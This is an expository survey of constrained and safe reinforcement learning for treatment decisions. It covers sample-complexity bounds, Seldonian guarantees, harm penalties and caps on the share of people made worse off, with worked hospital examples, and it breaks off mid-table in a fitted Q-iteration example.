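A guarantee for constrained learning has to cover two errors, the sub-optimality gap and the amount by which the policy exceeds its limit. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, studied problems that run indefinitely, where the aim is the best long-run average outcome and a second long-run average must stay above a floor. (A ceiling on a cost is the same thing with the sign reversed.) The learner has a simulator and can sample the next state after any action in any state. If the policy may miss both the best return and the floor by up to $\varepsilon$, the number of samples needed is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

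$$\frac{SA(B+H)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

$S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. $B$ bounds the expected time before the process settles into the states it will keep revisiting, and $H$ bounds how much the starting state can affect the long-run total outcome or cost. With 100 states, 5 actions, $B + H = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the expression gives a million samples, ignoring constants.

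If the policy must meet the floor exactly, the requirement becomes $SA(B+H)/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$, where $\zeta$ is the slack, the margin by which the most compliant policy clears the floor. A slack of 0.1 multiplies the million samples by 100, because the learner has to aim above the floor to be sure of clearing it. Raising its target can reduce the return by up to about $1/\zeta$ times the increase. To keep the lost return below $\varepsilon$, the increase must be of order $\varepsilon\zeta$, and estimating an average that precisely takes about $1/(\varepsilon\zeta)^2$ samples. Wei and colleagues also proved that no method that samples all state-action pairs equally can do substantially better in the worst case. Their upper bounds assume a technical condition on how much outcomes vary.

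A system that learns while treating people can hurt them by trying dangerous actions, a risk that learning in a simulator avoids. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this risk for problems with several objectives, such as speed and energy use, and a stated preference among them. With high probability, every policy the algorithm runs during $T$ episodes of learning satisfies the safety limits. The sub-optimality gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, so four times as many episodes halve it.

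The algorithm needs a policy known in advance to be safe, along with its cost $c_0$. In each episode it proposes a candidate policy based on optimistic estimates of the outcomes and computes a pessimistic estimate $U$ of the candidate's cost. If $U$ exceeds the limit $d$, the algorithm runs the safe policy with probability $(U - d)/(U - c_0)$ and the candidate otherwise. With a limit of 0.05, a safe policy that costs 0.01 and a candidate estimated at 0.20, it runs the safe policy 79% of the time, which makes the expected cost exactly 0.05 under that estimate. "Zero violation" therefore applies to the expected cost before the random choice between the two policies. People in the other 21% of episodes get a policy whose own expected cost may be four times the limit.

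The largest term in the gap is proportional to $\sqrt{A/T}$ and grows with the number of states and the number of steps per episode. It also contains the factor $(\text{number of steps the limit covers}/\text{slack of the safe policy})^2$, so halving the slack quadruples the term, and making up for that takes sixteen times as many episodes. If nobody knows a safe policy at the start, a longer version of the algorithm first learns one, and the total violation along the way stays below a bound that does not grow with $T$.

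### Changing the policy only when the data support it

Many organisations already have a policy, and their main worry is that a new one will be worse. In *safe policy improvement*, the learner has records collected under the existing policy $\pi_0$ and must produce a new policy $\hat\pi$ with

$$\Pr\big(J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\pi_0) - \epsilon\big) > 1 - \delta,$$

which is the form *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) gives. Here $\epsilon$ is a tolerated loss and $\delta$ the tolerated probability of error. The probability concerns the data. With $\delta = 0.05$, at most one dataset in twenty would lead the method to a policy that is worse on average by more than $\epsilon$. It does not mean that 95% of people do at least as well as before.

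*Baseline bootstrapping* pursues this aim by keeping the old policy wherever there are few records. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a minimum number of times an action must appear in a given state before the learner may change its probability. Suppose the minimum is 50, and a clinic has treated severe cases by giving drug A to 400 patients, drug B to 300 and drug C to 20. The new policy keeps giving C to the same small share of severe cases and gives everyone else whichever of A and B did better.

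Another option is to test the whole policy before adopting it. The method in *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) learns a policy that can abstain on some people, who then receive the baseline action. It then uses separate data to compute a lower confidence bound on the improvement, and keeps the baseline unless that bound is favourable. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, it returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time.

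Safe policy improvement guards a single quantity, the expected return. Philip Thomas and his co-authors extended the idea to any measure of undesirable behaviour the user can define, and named it *Seldonian* after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. In Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, an algorithm $a$ that receives data $D$ must satisfy

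$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $g$ is positive when the policy misbehaves. For sequential decisions, they let $g$ be the increase in some average harm relative to the initial policy.

The constraint applies to the algorithm because any particular policy either misbehaves or does not, and only the data are random. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, warn against simply searching through all policies that look safe at the 95% level. If 100 harmful policies each had an independent 5% chance of looking safe, at least one would pass 99% of the time. The Seldonian algorithm avoids this by using one part of the data to choose a single candidate that is likely to do well and pass the test, and the other part to test it. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays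 in place.

Thomas and colleagues tested the method on insulin dosing in a detailed simulator of human metabolism. They measured harm by the prevalence of low blood sugar, with especially large penalties for dangerously low levels. A standard algorithm often proposed dosing policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised it. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. Thomas and colleagues present this as a proof of principle and say that neither algorithm is meant for direct clinical use.

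Guarantees that hold for any distribution require a lot of data. Suppose a complication strikes 5% of patients, and a hospital wants 95% confidence that the true rate is at most one percentage point above the rate it observes. Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that each observation lies between 0 and 1, requires about 15,000 patients. A normal approximation requires about 1,300. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use such approximations *quasi-Seldonian*, because their error rate is only approximately $\delta$. The guarantee also requires that future patients resemble past ones. In 2022, Thomas's group published a version for populations whose demographics change, according to its UMass page, *AI Safety Research*.

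An algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" satisfies every such constraint, so the guarantee does not ensure any improvement for people whom the existing policy already treats badly. It is also unhelpful when there is no acceptable policy to fall back on.

### What an average limit permits

A limit of 0.05 on expected cost is satisfied if everyone bears a cost of 0.05, or if one person in twenty bears a cost of 1 and the rest bear none. Whether the second case is objectionable depends partly on what the decision-maker knew. If all the patients have the same record, each of them faced the same 5% risk, and anyone who thinks the benefits were worth that risk can defend the policy by appealing to each patient's prospects, as defenders of the average do. But if one patient in twenty has kidney disease and the drug damages the kidneys of exactly those patients, the expected cost is still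 0.05, yet the doctor could have identified in advance who would be harmed.

An unrestricted policy that maximises an outcome including kidney damage would withhold a drug from patients it harms on balance. If the designer instead removes the damage from the outcome and only limits its expected level, the policy can give those patients the drug as long as the limit has not been reached. A constraint on expected cost can therefore protect them less than maximisation does.

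Wei and colleagues' guarantee applies to mixtures of policies, in which the system draws one fixed policy at random at the start of a run and follows it forever. An optimal mixture needs at most two policies. If each run is one patient's lifelong treatment, the average cost across patients can meet the limit while some patients always follow a policy that exceeds it.

Guarding a baseline has the same weakness. With a large enough sample, the earlier drug that benefits 80% of people and harms 20% will pass any test of average improvement over no treatment. More data makes approval more certain without lowering the harm rate.

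The protection is better when the average covers only one person's experience. In the insulin study, each history was one simulated day. Thomas and colleagues suggest adapting doses to each individual and using a Seldonian test to check that the change does not increase that individual's low blood sugar. If the change passes, the patient may still have worse days than before, but one patient's gains can no longer offset another's losses in the average.

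### Limits on each state or each run

The usual reply to the kidney example is to apply the limit in every state, so that the expected future cost must stay below $d$ for people with each recorded set of characteristics. This protects the patients with kidney disease, but it can lower the average gain. Suppose a drug gives half of a population a gain of 10 points and the other half a gain of 2, and causes a stroke in 10% of the people treated in each half. An overall limit of 0.05 strokes per person lets the hospital treat the whole first half, for a mean gain of 5. Applying the same limit within each half lets it treat only half of each, for a mean gain of 3. Both policies cause the same number of strokes, so the second gives up 2 points of average gain only to spread the risk more evenly.

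Some states may also have no acceptable action. A patient who is already very ill may face a stroke risk above 5% under every treatment, and a uniform 5% limit would rule out every policy. The limit has to vary with the state, perhaps based on the risk under the existing policy. Li, Shu and colleagues cover limits on individual time steps, but those limits still apply to an expected cost, averaged over everyone who reaches the step.

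Another reply is to limit the probability of a bad run. In a toy example by Paternain and colleagues, an agent must cross a river by a short, unsafe bridge or a longer, safe one. When required to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability, it learns to take the safe one. If a run costs 1 when it goes wrong and 0 otherwise, its expected cost equals the probability of going wrong, so the mathematics of expected-cost constraints still applies.

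Discounting can break the equivalence. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a disaster at step 50 adds only about 0.08 to the discounted cost, so a limit of 0.01 would permit such a disaster in 13% of runs. Limiting the chance that a *total* cost exceeds some threshold requires the state to record the running total. If the total can take 20 values, there are 20 times as many states, and a sample requirement proportional to $S$, like Wei and colleagues', grows by the same factor. Lowering the permitted probability towards the minimum achievable shrinks the slack $\zeta$, and the data needed for exact compliance grow as $1/\zeta^2$.

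A limit on the probability of a bad run also doesn't account for how bad those runs are, so some researchers constrain the CVaR of the cost instead. Neither kind of limit compares a person's outcome with what it would have been otherwise. In the five-person example, a rule against outcomes below 2 would favour the intervention because it raises A from 1 to 4. E falls from 9 to 7, which is still well above the threshold, so only a constraint on the change itself, such as a harm cap, would count that loss.

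## Capping the share of people made worse off

A decision-maker can account for losses like E's by giving them extra weight in the objective or by limiting how many people suffer them. The two approaches are nearly equivalent. Both require the harm rate in each group, which data usually narrow only to a range, but we first assume the rate is known because that makes the rules easier to follow.

### Making a loss count for more than a gain

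Maximising the mean gives benefit and harm equal weight. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting a further $\beta$ times the harm, so that the worth of an action relative to the reference is

$$\text{benefit value} - (1+\beta)\,\text{harm value}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, a decision-maker accepts one more unit of expected harm only in return for two more units of expected benefit. In one example, two treatments each leave 80% of patients alive. The first has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, and the second has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. The first is worth 0.3 and the second $0.3 - 0.1\beta$, so any positive $\beta$ favours the first.

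This differs from ordinary risk aversion, which penalises variation whatever its source. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a normally distributed return with a mean and standard deviation of $100. Her assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel the investment and hand back the $80. If the assistant subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return, the certain $10 is never the best option, because the market risk Alice had already accepted counts against the trade. Cancelling is best once the multiple exceeds about 0.003. If the assistant instead penalises harm relative to leaving the investment alone, Alice's expected return never falls. Multiplying by 20 is then best for $\beta$ below about 12, and the certain $10 is best above that.

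Richens and colleagues also applied the penalty to doses of the drug aripiprazole, using a model fitted to data from randomised trials and a zero dose as the reference. The best dose was 19.3 mg a day with no penalty and 17.3 mg with $\beta = 100$. Near the best dose, the average benefit is almost flat while harm rises steeply with the dose, so a lower dose could cut harm by 90% and the average benefit by only 2%. These figures depend on assumptions about how one patient's responses to different doses are related, because trial data don't show this relationship.

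For outcomes such as recovery or survival, Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2023), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, assign a value to treating each of the four possible kinds of patient. Here $c$ is the cost of treating, $u_g$ is the gain from a useful treatment, and $u_l$ is the loss from a harmful one:

| | Would recover untreated | Would not recover untreated |
|---|---|---|
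| Would recover if treated | Harmless: $-c$ | Useful: $u_g - c$ |
| Would not recover if treated | Harmful: $-u_l - c$ | Useless: $-c$ |

Someone who thinks that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one sets $u_l$ above $u_g$. Let $b(x)$ be the share of a group that the treatment benefits and $\mathrm{HR}(x)$ the share that it harms. Treating the group is worth $u_g b(x) - u_l \mathrm{HR}(x) - c$ per person. Since $b(x) = \tau(x) + \mathrm{HR}(x)$, this is positive when

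$$\tau(x) > \Big(\frac{u_l}{u_g} - 1\Big)\mathrm{HR}(x) + \frac{c}{u_g}.$$

If treating costs nothing, this is the same as the harm penalty with $\beta = u_l/u_g - 1$. The doctor who treats only when the chance of benefit is more than three times the chance of harm has $\beta = 2$. Someone who thinks failing to save a patient is worse than causing a death has a negative $\beta$, and will treat some groups even though treatment makes their outcomes worse on average.

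A utility that depends only on the action and the observed outcome cannot produce this asymmetry. The harmful and harmless cells differ only in whether the patient recovers after treatment, and so do the useless and useful cells. Such a utility must therefore assign the same value to both differences. In the table, the first difference is $u_l$ and the second is $u_g$, so $u_l$ would have to equal $u_g$.

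Richens and colleagues prove a broader result. Under mild conditions, for every objective based on observed outcomes, some change in how treatments affect individuals would make the objective favour an action with more harm and no more expected utility than an alternative. For example, suppose a designer penalises deaths after the second of their two treatments more heavily, because that is the treatment that kills. If the disease changes so that the two treatments swap effects, each still leaves 80% of patients alive, but the penalty now steers doctors towards the treatment that kills. A harm penalty avoids this only if the decision-maker knows how individual effects have changed, since the survival rates look the same as before. The theorem does not establish how likely such changes are.

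### The best rule under a harm cap

A harm cap replaces the weight with a limit. Wu and colleagues take no treatment as the reference and look for the policy with the highest mean outcome among those that harm at most a share $\lambda$ of the population:

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_x \Pr(x)\,\pi(x)\,\mathrm{HR}(x) \le \lambda.$$

Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability of treating a person in group $x$, so that it can take any value from 0 to 1. The problem has the same form as a limit on strokes, with counterfactual harm as the cost, and a penalty weight solves it in the same way. For a given $\beta$, the penalised gain is

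$$\sum_x \Pr(x)\,\pi(x)\,\big[\tau(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{HR}(x)\big].$$

The penalised gain, which is the mean gain minus $\beta$ times the share of people harmed, is largest when the policy treats exactly the groups with $\tau(x) > \beta\,\mathrm{HR}(x)$. If we raise $\beta$ from zero until this policy harms exactly a share $\lambda$, no other policy within the cap can have a higher mean gain. Any such policy has a penalised gain no higher than this one's, and adding back the penalty adds at most $\beta\lambda$ to its gain and exactly $\beta\lambda$ to this one's.

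The optimal rule thus treats a group when its average effect exceeds $\beta$ times its harm rate, or equivalently when its benefit rate exceeds $1 + \beta$ times its harm rate. Wu and colleagues sort people into four kinds according to their group's average effect and harm rate:

| | Average effect above zero | Average effect zero or below |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment harms some | Depends on the cap | Do not treat |
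| Treatment harms nobody | Treat | Do not treat |

Only the top-left cell involves a trade-off. In the bottom-right cell, the treatment doesn't change anyone's recovery, because if no one in a group is harmed and the average gain is zero, no one benefits either.

If the ordinary rule of treating every group with a positive average effect harms no more than a share $\lambda$ of the population, the cap makes no difference and $\beta = 0$.

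### A worked example

Suppose a hospital's patients divide equally into three age bands:

| Age band | Benefit rate | Harm rate | Average effect | Effect ÷ harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | unlimited |
| Middle-aged | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3 |
| Old | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.4 |

All three average effects are positive, so the policy with the best average treats everyone. It gains $(0.60 + 0.60 + 0.10)/3 = 0.433$ recoveries per patient and harms $(0 + 0.20 + 0.25)/3 = 15\%$ of patients.

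Now impose a cap of 5%. The hospital can treat all the young at no cost in harm, for a gain of 0.20. The middle-aged come next, since they offer 3 units of gain per unit of harm against 0.4 for the old. Treating all of them would harm 6.7% of patients, so the hospital can treat only three quarters. That adds 0.15 and brings the total to 0.35. Other caps work in the same way:

| Harm cap | Penalty weight $\beta$ | Middle-aged treated | Old treated | Gain |
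|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 or more | none | none | 0.200 |
| 5% | 3 | 75% | none | 0.350 |
| 10% | 0.4 | all | 40% | 0.413 |
| 15% or more | 0 | all | all | 0.433 |

With $\beta = 3$, moving the cap from 5% to 6% raises the gain by 0.03. Among a thousand patients, ten more suffer harm and forty more benefit.

If the hospital has to treat all of an age band or none of it, its best option under the 5% cap is to treat only the young, for a gain of 0.20. Treating all the middle-aged would harm 6.7% of patients, and treating all the old would harm 8.3%. As in the stroke example, no penalty weight closes this gap. Wu and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that the penalised effect varies smoothly across the population, so that almost nobody is exactly on the threshold. Ben-Michael and colleagues consider only policies that treat a group entirely or not at all, and leave randomised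 policies to future work.

### Turning a cap into a pair of weights

Each binding cap corresponds to a ratio of the loss from a harmful treatment to the gain from a useful one, $u_l/u_g = 1 + \beta$. The hospital with the 5% cap behaves as if causing a loss were four times as bad as failing to prevent one. With a 10% cap the ratio is 1.4. Wu and colleagues suggest trying several pairs of weights, calculating the harm rate each implies, and considering those rates when choosing. This also helps avoid caps so tight that nobody gets the treatment or so loose that they change nothing.

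Their conversion formula is wrong, however. For weights $\lambda_1$ on benefit and $\lambda_2$ on harm, they give $\beta = \lambda_2/(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)$. Equal weights should give $\beta = 0$, because benefit minus harm is the average effect, but their formula divides by zero in that case. Rearranging $\lambda_1 b(x) > \lambda_2\,\mathrm{HR}(x)$ gives $\beta = \lambda_2/\lambda_1 - 1$, which agrees with Ben-Michael and colleagues.

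Ben-Michael and colleagues also describe a capped problem, but they minimise the share of people who miss a useful treatment, subject to limits on the share harmed and the share treated. When the harm cap binds on the ordinary rule and the number of treatments is unlimited, the resulting policy is the same as Wu and colleagues', because ranking groups by $b/\mathrm{HR}$ is the same as ranking them by $\tau/\mathrm{HR} = b/\mathrm{HR} - 1$. The policies can differ when the cap is loose. Suppose a treatment benefits 20% of a population and harms 30%, and the cap is 30%. The policy that minimises missed benefits treats everyone and lowers the recovery rate by ten points, while the policy that maximises the mean treats nobody.

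### Learning the capped rule from data

To estimate the rule, Wu and colleagues use some parts of the data to estimate the average effect and the harm rate in each group, and the remaining part to search for the value of $\beta$ at which the estimated harm equals the cap. They show that the shortfall in penalised gain shrinks roughly with the square of the estimation error. This is because, if the estimates are off by at most $\epsilon$, the policy errs only on people whose true penalised effect is within about $\epsilon$ of zero. Under the smoothness assumption, the share of such people is proportional to $\epsilon$, and each mistake lowers the penalised gain by at most about $\epsilon$.

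The guarantee applies to the penalised gain, so a learned policy can have a tiny shortfall and still slightly exceed the cap if extra recoveries offset the extra harm. The result also assumes that the harm rate can be estimated, which requires more than trial data.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion*, instead cap an upper bound on the harm rate. To motivate this, they compare a policy that helps 50% of patients and harms 30% with one that helps 15% and harms nobody. The first has the higher average effect, 0.20 against 0.15, but penalizing the harm rate with a weight above one sixth reverses the ranking. Their policies assign each person a probability of treatment. If the policy has a fixed form with finitely many parameters, its sub-optimality gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the sample size $n$. For richer classes,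 they prove only that the gap goes to zero as $n$ grows.

Li and colleagues tested the method on records of 2,570 people from a study of job training, with simulated outcomes for each person both with and without the training. By construction, the training harmed 252 people, and the cap allowed 50. The table gives averages over repeated runs, for the version with the less cautious bound and no treatment cost:

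| Policy | People harmed | Net gain in good outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best average, no cap | 114 | 584 |
| Capped | 43 | 237 |

The capped policy stayed within the limit, but its gain was less than half that of the uncapped policy. Giving the training to a random 38% of the people the uncapped policy selected would also have harmed about 43 people, with a net gain of about 222. In the other dataset, of infants whose families received specialist home visits, the capped policy gained 84 and a similar random draw would have gained about 85. So the capped policies did little or no better than a random draw at finding people with a good ratio of benefit to harm. A real decision-maker could not set the odds of the draw so exactly without knowing the true harm.

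Li and colleagues also tried a common advertising objective that counts a success whenever a purchase follows an advert, so it credits the advert with purchases that would have happened anyway. On the job-training data, the policy learned from this objective without the cap harmed about 251 of the 252 people who could be harmed.

### Several treatments and a policy already in place

Hospital patients are usually already being treated, and patients with the same record may be on different drugs. A new policy changes treatment for some of them. Scauda and colleagues therefore measure harm relative to each person's current treatment, and look for the changes that raise the mean outcome most while keeping the worst-case harm within a cap. The worst case is the largest harm compatible with the known distribution of outcomes under each treatment.

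In many cases, they prove, the solution is a ranking. For people in group $x$ on treatment $z$, the *priority score* is

$$\Lambda(z, x) = \frac{\text{average gain from moving to the group's best treatment}}{\text{worst-case harm from that move}}.$$

The hospital moves people in order of their score until it reaches the cap. When there are two treatments, the harm rate is known and nobody starts on the drug, the score is $\tau/\mathrm{HR}$, which is the last column in the age-band table.

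Their numerical example has two groups, three treatments and recovery as the outcome. In group G1 the best treatment is 1, with a 65% recovery rate, and in group G2 it is 2, with 95%. A patient harmed by the move recovers on the current treatment and would not on the best one. The worst-case harm rate is therefore the smaller of the recovery rate on the current treatment and the failure rate on the best. For the people not already on their group's best treatment, this gives:

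| Group | Current treatment | Recovery rate | Gain from moving | Worst-case harm | Score | Rank by gain | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 3.33 | 1 | 3 |
| G1 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.25 | 2 | 4 |
| G2 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8.00 | 3 | 1 |
| G2 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6.00 | 4 | 2 |

Patients in G1 have the most to gain, but those in G2 go first because their best treatment fails so rarely that few of them can be made worse off. Suppose each of the six combinations of group and treatment covers a sixth of the patients, and the cap on worst-case harm is 2%. Ranking by score, the hospital can move everyone in G2 to treatment 2 and about 13% of the G1 patients who are on treatment 0, for a gain of 0.128. Ranking by gain, it would reach the cap after moving 80% of those G1 patients, for a gain of only 0.067.

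Scauda and colleagues present the ranking as a partial way around the dispute between Dawid and Senn on one side and Mueller and Pearl on the other. The drug in that dispute harms 21% of men and no women, and its average effect is 0.28 for both. They say that whether to give the drug to men is hard to settle, but that giving women priority should be uncontroversial if not everyone can have it. The score is infinite for women and $0.28/0.21 \approx 1.3$ for men.

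Measuring harm relative to the status quo also makes bad treatments harder to withdraw. Suppose 40% of a group recover on the drug they now receive and 60% would recover without it. Withdrawing the drug raises the recovery rate by 0.20, but up to 40% of the group could recover only because of it, so the score is 0.20/0.40 = 0.5. Under a tight cap, the hospital may have to keep most of these patients on the drug even though it makes them worse off on average.

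### Why people move straight to the best treatment

In Scauda and colleagues' solution, everyone who changes treatment goes directly to the best one for their group. A cautious doctor might expect a limit on harm to favour smaller steps, such as a move from the worst treatment to a middling one.

When the outcome is recovery, a treatment with a higher recovery rate offers a larger gain and a smaller or equal worst-case harm, so moving patients to an intermediate treatment instead has no advantage. For example, 55% of G2 patients recover on treatment 0. Moving them to treatment 1 raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points but could harm up to 35% of them, because 35% do not recover on treatment 1. Moving them to treatment 2 raises the rate by 40 points and could harm at most 5%.

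For other outcomes, the result requires the best treatment to *dominate* the others, meaning that it improves the whole distribution of outcomes compared with each of them. The distributions are then consistent with each person doing at least as well on the best treatment as on the middling one, however people's outcomes on the best treatment relate to their outcomes on the current one. In that case, anyone who would lose by moving to the best treatment would lose at least as much by moving to the middling one. The worst-case harm of moving to the middling treatment is therefore at least as large as that of moving directly to the best.

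Scauda and colleagues show with an example that direct moves can fail without dominance. Everyone starts on treatment 0, under which 30% of people have an outcome of 2 and the rest have 0. Treatment 1 gives everyone 1. Treatment 2 gives 60% of people 2 and the rest 0, so it has the highest mean. With a cap of 0.3 on worst-case harm value, the hospital can move everyone to treatment 1, because 30% of people would lose 1 point each, which just meets the cap. The mean would rise by 0.4. Moving everyone to treatment 2 could make 30% of people lose 2 points each, for a harm value of 0.6. The hospital could therefore move only half of them, and the mean would rise by 0.3, less than with treatment 1.

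The theorem also requires that a loss of 2 counts no more than two losses of 1. The harm rate and the harm value both meet this condition, but squared losses do not, so people who care most about severe losses cannot rely on the result. The result also differs from the budget case, where a cheap, middling treatment may be the best use of limited money even if a better one exists.

### Treating equal patients by lot

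Under the 5% cap, the hospital gives the drug to three quarters of the middle-aged patients. Their records are identical, so it has to choose them by lottery. The solution of Scauda and colleagues also uses a lottery for people whose score is exactly at the threshold.

A fair draw can be defended as giving equal patients equal chances when a hospital has too few doses, but here the drug is plentiful and only the cap creates the shortage. Every middle-aged patient has an 80% chance of recovering with the drug and a 20% chance without it, so those who lose the draw miss a treatment they would have wanted. The draw reduces the number of people harmed only by treating fewer patients, and those who are treated face the same risk of harm as they would without a cap.

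Treating all middle-aged patients alike does not answer the objection to the cap, because treating none of them lowers the gain from 0.35 to 0.20 and leaves the whole age group worse off than a lottery would. Learning more about the patients is more promising. If blood pressure or a patient's own preference predicts who benefits, the hospital can treat the people with the best prospects and rely less on chance. If the extra information predicts nothing, choosing patients by it is no better than a lottery, and people are less likely to recognise that the choice is arbitrary.

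The cap also makes one patient's treatment depend on who else the hospital counts. Suppose the hospital adds a fourth age band of the same size, made up of children whom the drug does not affect. Treating all the middle-aged now harms exactly 5% of the enlarged population, so all of them get the drug, although nothing about them has changed. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) limits the expected number of people harmed to a fixed share of everyone to whom the policy applies, but also points to settings where the chance of harm among the people treated should be controlled instead. If the hospital instead limited harm to 5% of the patients it treats, it could treat only a third of the middle-aged in the original example, for a total gain of 0.267.

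The 5% cap, like a limit on expected cost, applies to the average over all patients, and here everyone harmed under it is middle-aged. With a 5% limit within each age band, the hospital would treat all the young, a quarter of the middle-aged and a fifth of the old, and the gain would fall from 0.35 to 0.257. Scauda and colleagues add that with separate limits for each group, a single score is generally no longer enough to rank everyone.

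A fixed penalty weight removes the need for a lottery, and whether a group is treated no longer depends on who else is in the population. With $\beta = 2.5$ the hospital treats all the middle-aged, and with $\beta = 3.5$ it treats none. A tie occurs only if a group's ratio equals the weight, and then treating everyone in the group is as good as treating no one. But the weight does not limit the total share of people harmed. With $\beta = 2.5$, a hospital whose patients were all middle-aged would treat all of them and harm 20%.

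## Capping harm over a sequence of decisions

Li, Wu and Shi extend the harm penalty to decisions made in sequence, such as a doctor's monthly choices for a chronically ill patient. They subtract the penalty from the outcome at every step and look for the policy with the highest discounted sum of what remains. At step $t$, action $a$ is worth

$$R_t(a) = Y_t(a) - \beta\,\mathrm{HR}(X_t; a, a').$$

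The decision-maker chooses the reference action $a'$ in advance, for example the gentlest treatment. The deduction from the reward at each step is $\beta$ times the harm rate, so with $\beta = 5$ and a harm rate of 24%, it is 1.2 points. Everyone in the same state who gets the same action has the same deduction, because nobody can tell which of them the action harmed. The objective over time is $J(\pi) = J_Y(\pi) - \beta J_{\mathrm{HR}}(\pi)$, where $J_Y$ is the ordinary expected return and $J_{\mathrm{HR}}$ is the expected discounted sum of the harm rates.

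### The harm rate under an assumed correlation

No data show directly how a person's two potential outcomes are related, so Li, Wu and Shi assume a *copula*, a function that joins two separate distributions into a joint one. Their main choice, the Gaussian copula, has a single parameter $\rho$, the correlation between the two potential outcomes among people in the same state. Let $m$ be the mean advantage of action $a$ over the reference in state $x$, and let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ be the standard deviations of the outcome under the action and under the reference. The harm rate is then

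$$\mathrm{HR} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma_{\text{effect}}}\right), \qquad \sigma_{\text{effect}}^2 = \sigma_1^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0 + \sigma_0^2.$$

This is the normal model from Kallus's example, except that the means and standard deviations can differ between states and actions. Li, Wu and Shi derive it assuming only a Gaussian copula, but it also requires the outcomes under each action to be normally distributed.

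Suppose an action has a mean advantage of 1 over the reference and both standard deviations are 1:

| $\rho$ | Standard deviation of the effect | Harm rate | Harm value | Advantage minus 5 × harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.00 | 31% | 0.40 | −0.54 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 24% | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 16% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.3% | 0.002 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 1.00 |

Two analysts with the same data and the same penalty weight of 5 would make opposite decisions if one assumed $\rho = 0$ and the other $\rho = 0.5$. Harm is possible even at $\rho = 1$, where the harm rate would be 16% if the standard deviations were 1 and 2.

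Chaoge, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* that randomisation doesn't reveal $\rho$. They suggest using expert knowledge to narrow its range, and note that experts can often at least say whether it is positive. For instance, people who would do well on a drug may also tend to do well without it, which would make $\rho$ positive. In the example, assuming $\rho \ge 0$ lowers the highest possible harm rate from 31% to 24%.

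Li, Wu and Shi also recommend varying $\rho$ over a plausible range, but that tests only one family of copulas. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) sets out the Makarov bounds, which apply when we know only the two separate distributions. In the example, they allow any harm rate from 0 to about 62%, twice the highest rate under any Gaussian copula. At the upper bound, 62% of people lose a tiny amount and the other 38% gain about 2.6 points each. *Causal inference with ordinal outcomes* (2026) therefore recommends repeating such an analysis with several copula families and reporting the results by rank correlation, which has the same meaning in every family.

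### From adjusted records to a policy

The method starts from records of $N$ people over $T$ steps. For each action, the analyst regresses the outcome on the state to estimate the mean, then regresses the squared errors on the state to estimate the variance. The formula turns these estimates into harm rates, and the analyst subtracts $\beta$ times the estimated harm rate from each recorded outcome. The reference action's harm rate is zero by definition, so the analyst sets it to zero directly, because the formula would return one half for any $\rho$ below 1.

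The result is a list of $n = NT$ records $(x_i, a_i, \hat r_i, x_i')$, each with a state, an action, an adjusted outcome and the next state. Li, Wu and Shi assume that the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the choice of action and what followed.

They then apply *fitted Q-iteration*. Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, described this kind of learning, which estimates a *Q-function* from recorded steps. $Q(x,a)$ is the expected discounted total from taking action $a$ in state $x$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. The algorithm has five steps:

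1. Take the $n$ adjusted records, divide them into $K$ batches, and choose a class of functions to fit, such as linear functions.
2. Start with a Q-function $\hat Q_0$ that is zero everywhere.
3. In round $k$, compute a target for each record in batch $k$: $\hat r_i + \gamma \max_b \hat Q_{k-1}(x_i', b)$. This is the adjusted outcome plus the discounted value of the best next action $b$, according to the previous round.
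4. Choose $\hat Q_k$ as the function in the class with the smallest squared error in predicting these targets from $x_i$ and $a_i$. Return to step 3 until $K$ rounds are complete.
5. Return the policy that picks the action with the highest $\hat Q_K(x,a)$ in each state.

Each round looks one step further ahead. Suppose an ill patient has an outcome of 5 in every month on medication and stays ill. Surgery gives 3 in the month of the operation, after which the patient has 6 every month. Every patient loses 2 points in the month of surgery, so the harm rate is 100%, and with $\beta = 1$ the adjusted outcome is 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and plenty of data, the rounds give:

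| Round | Ill, medication | Ill, surgery | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
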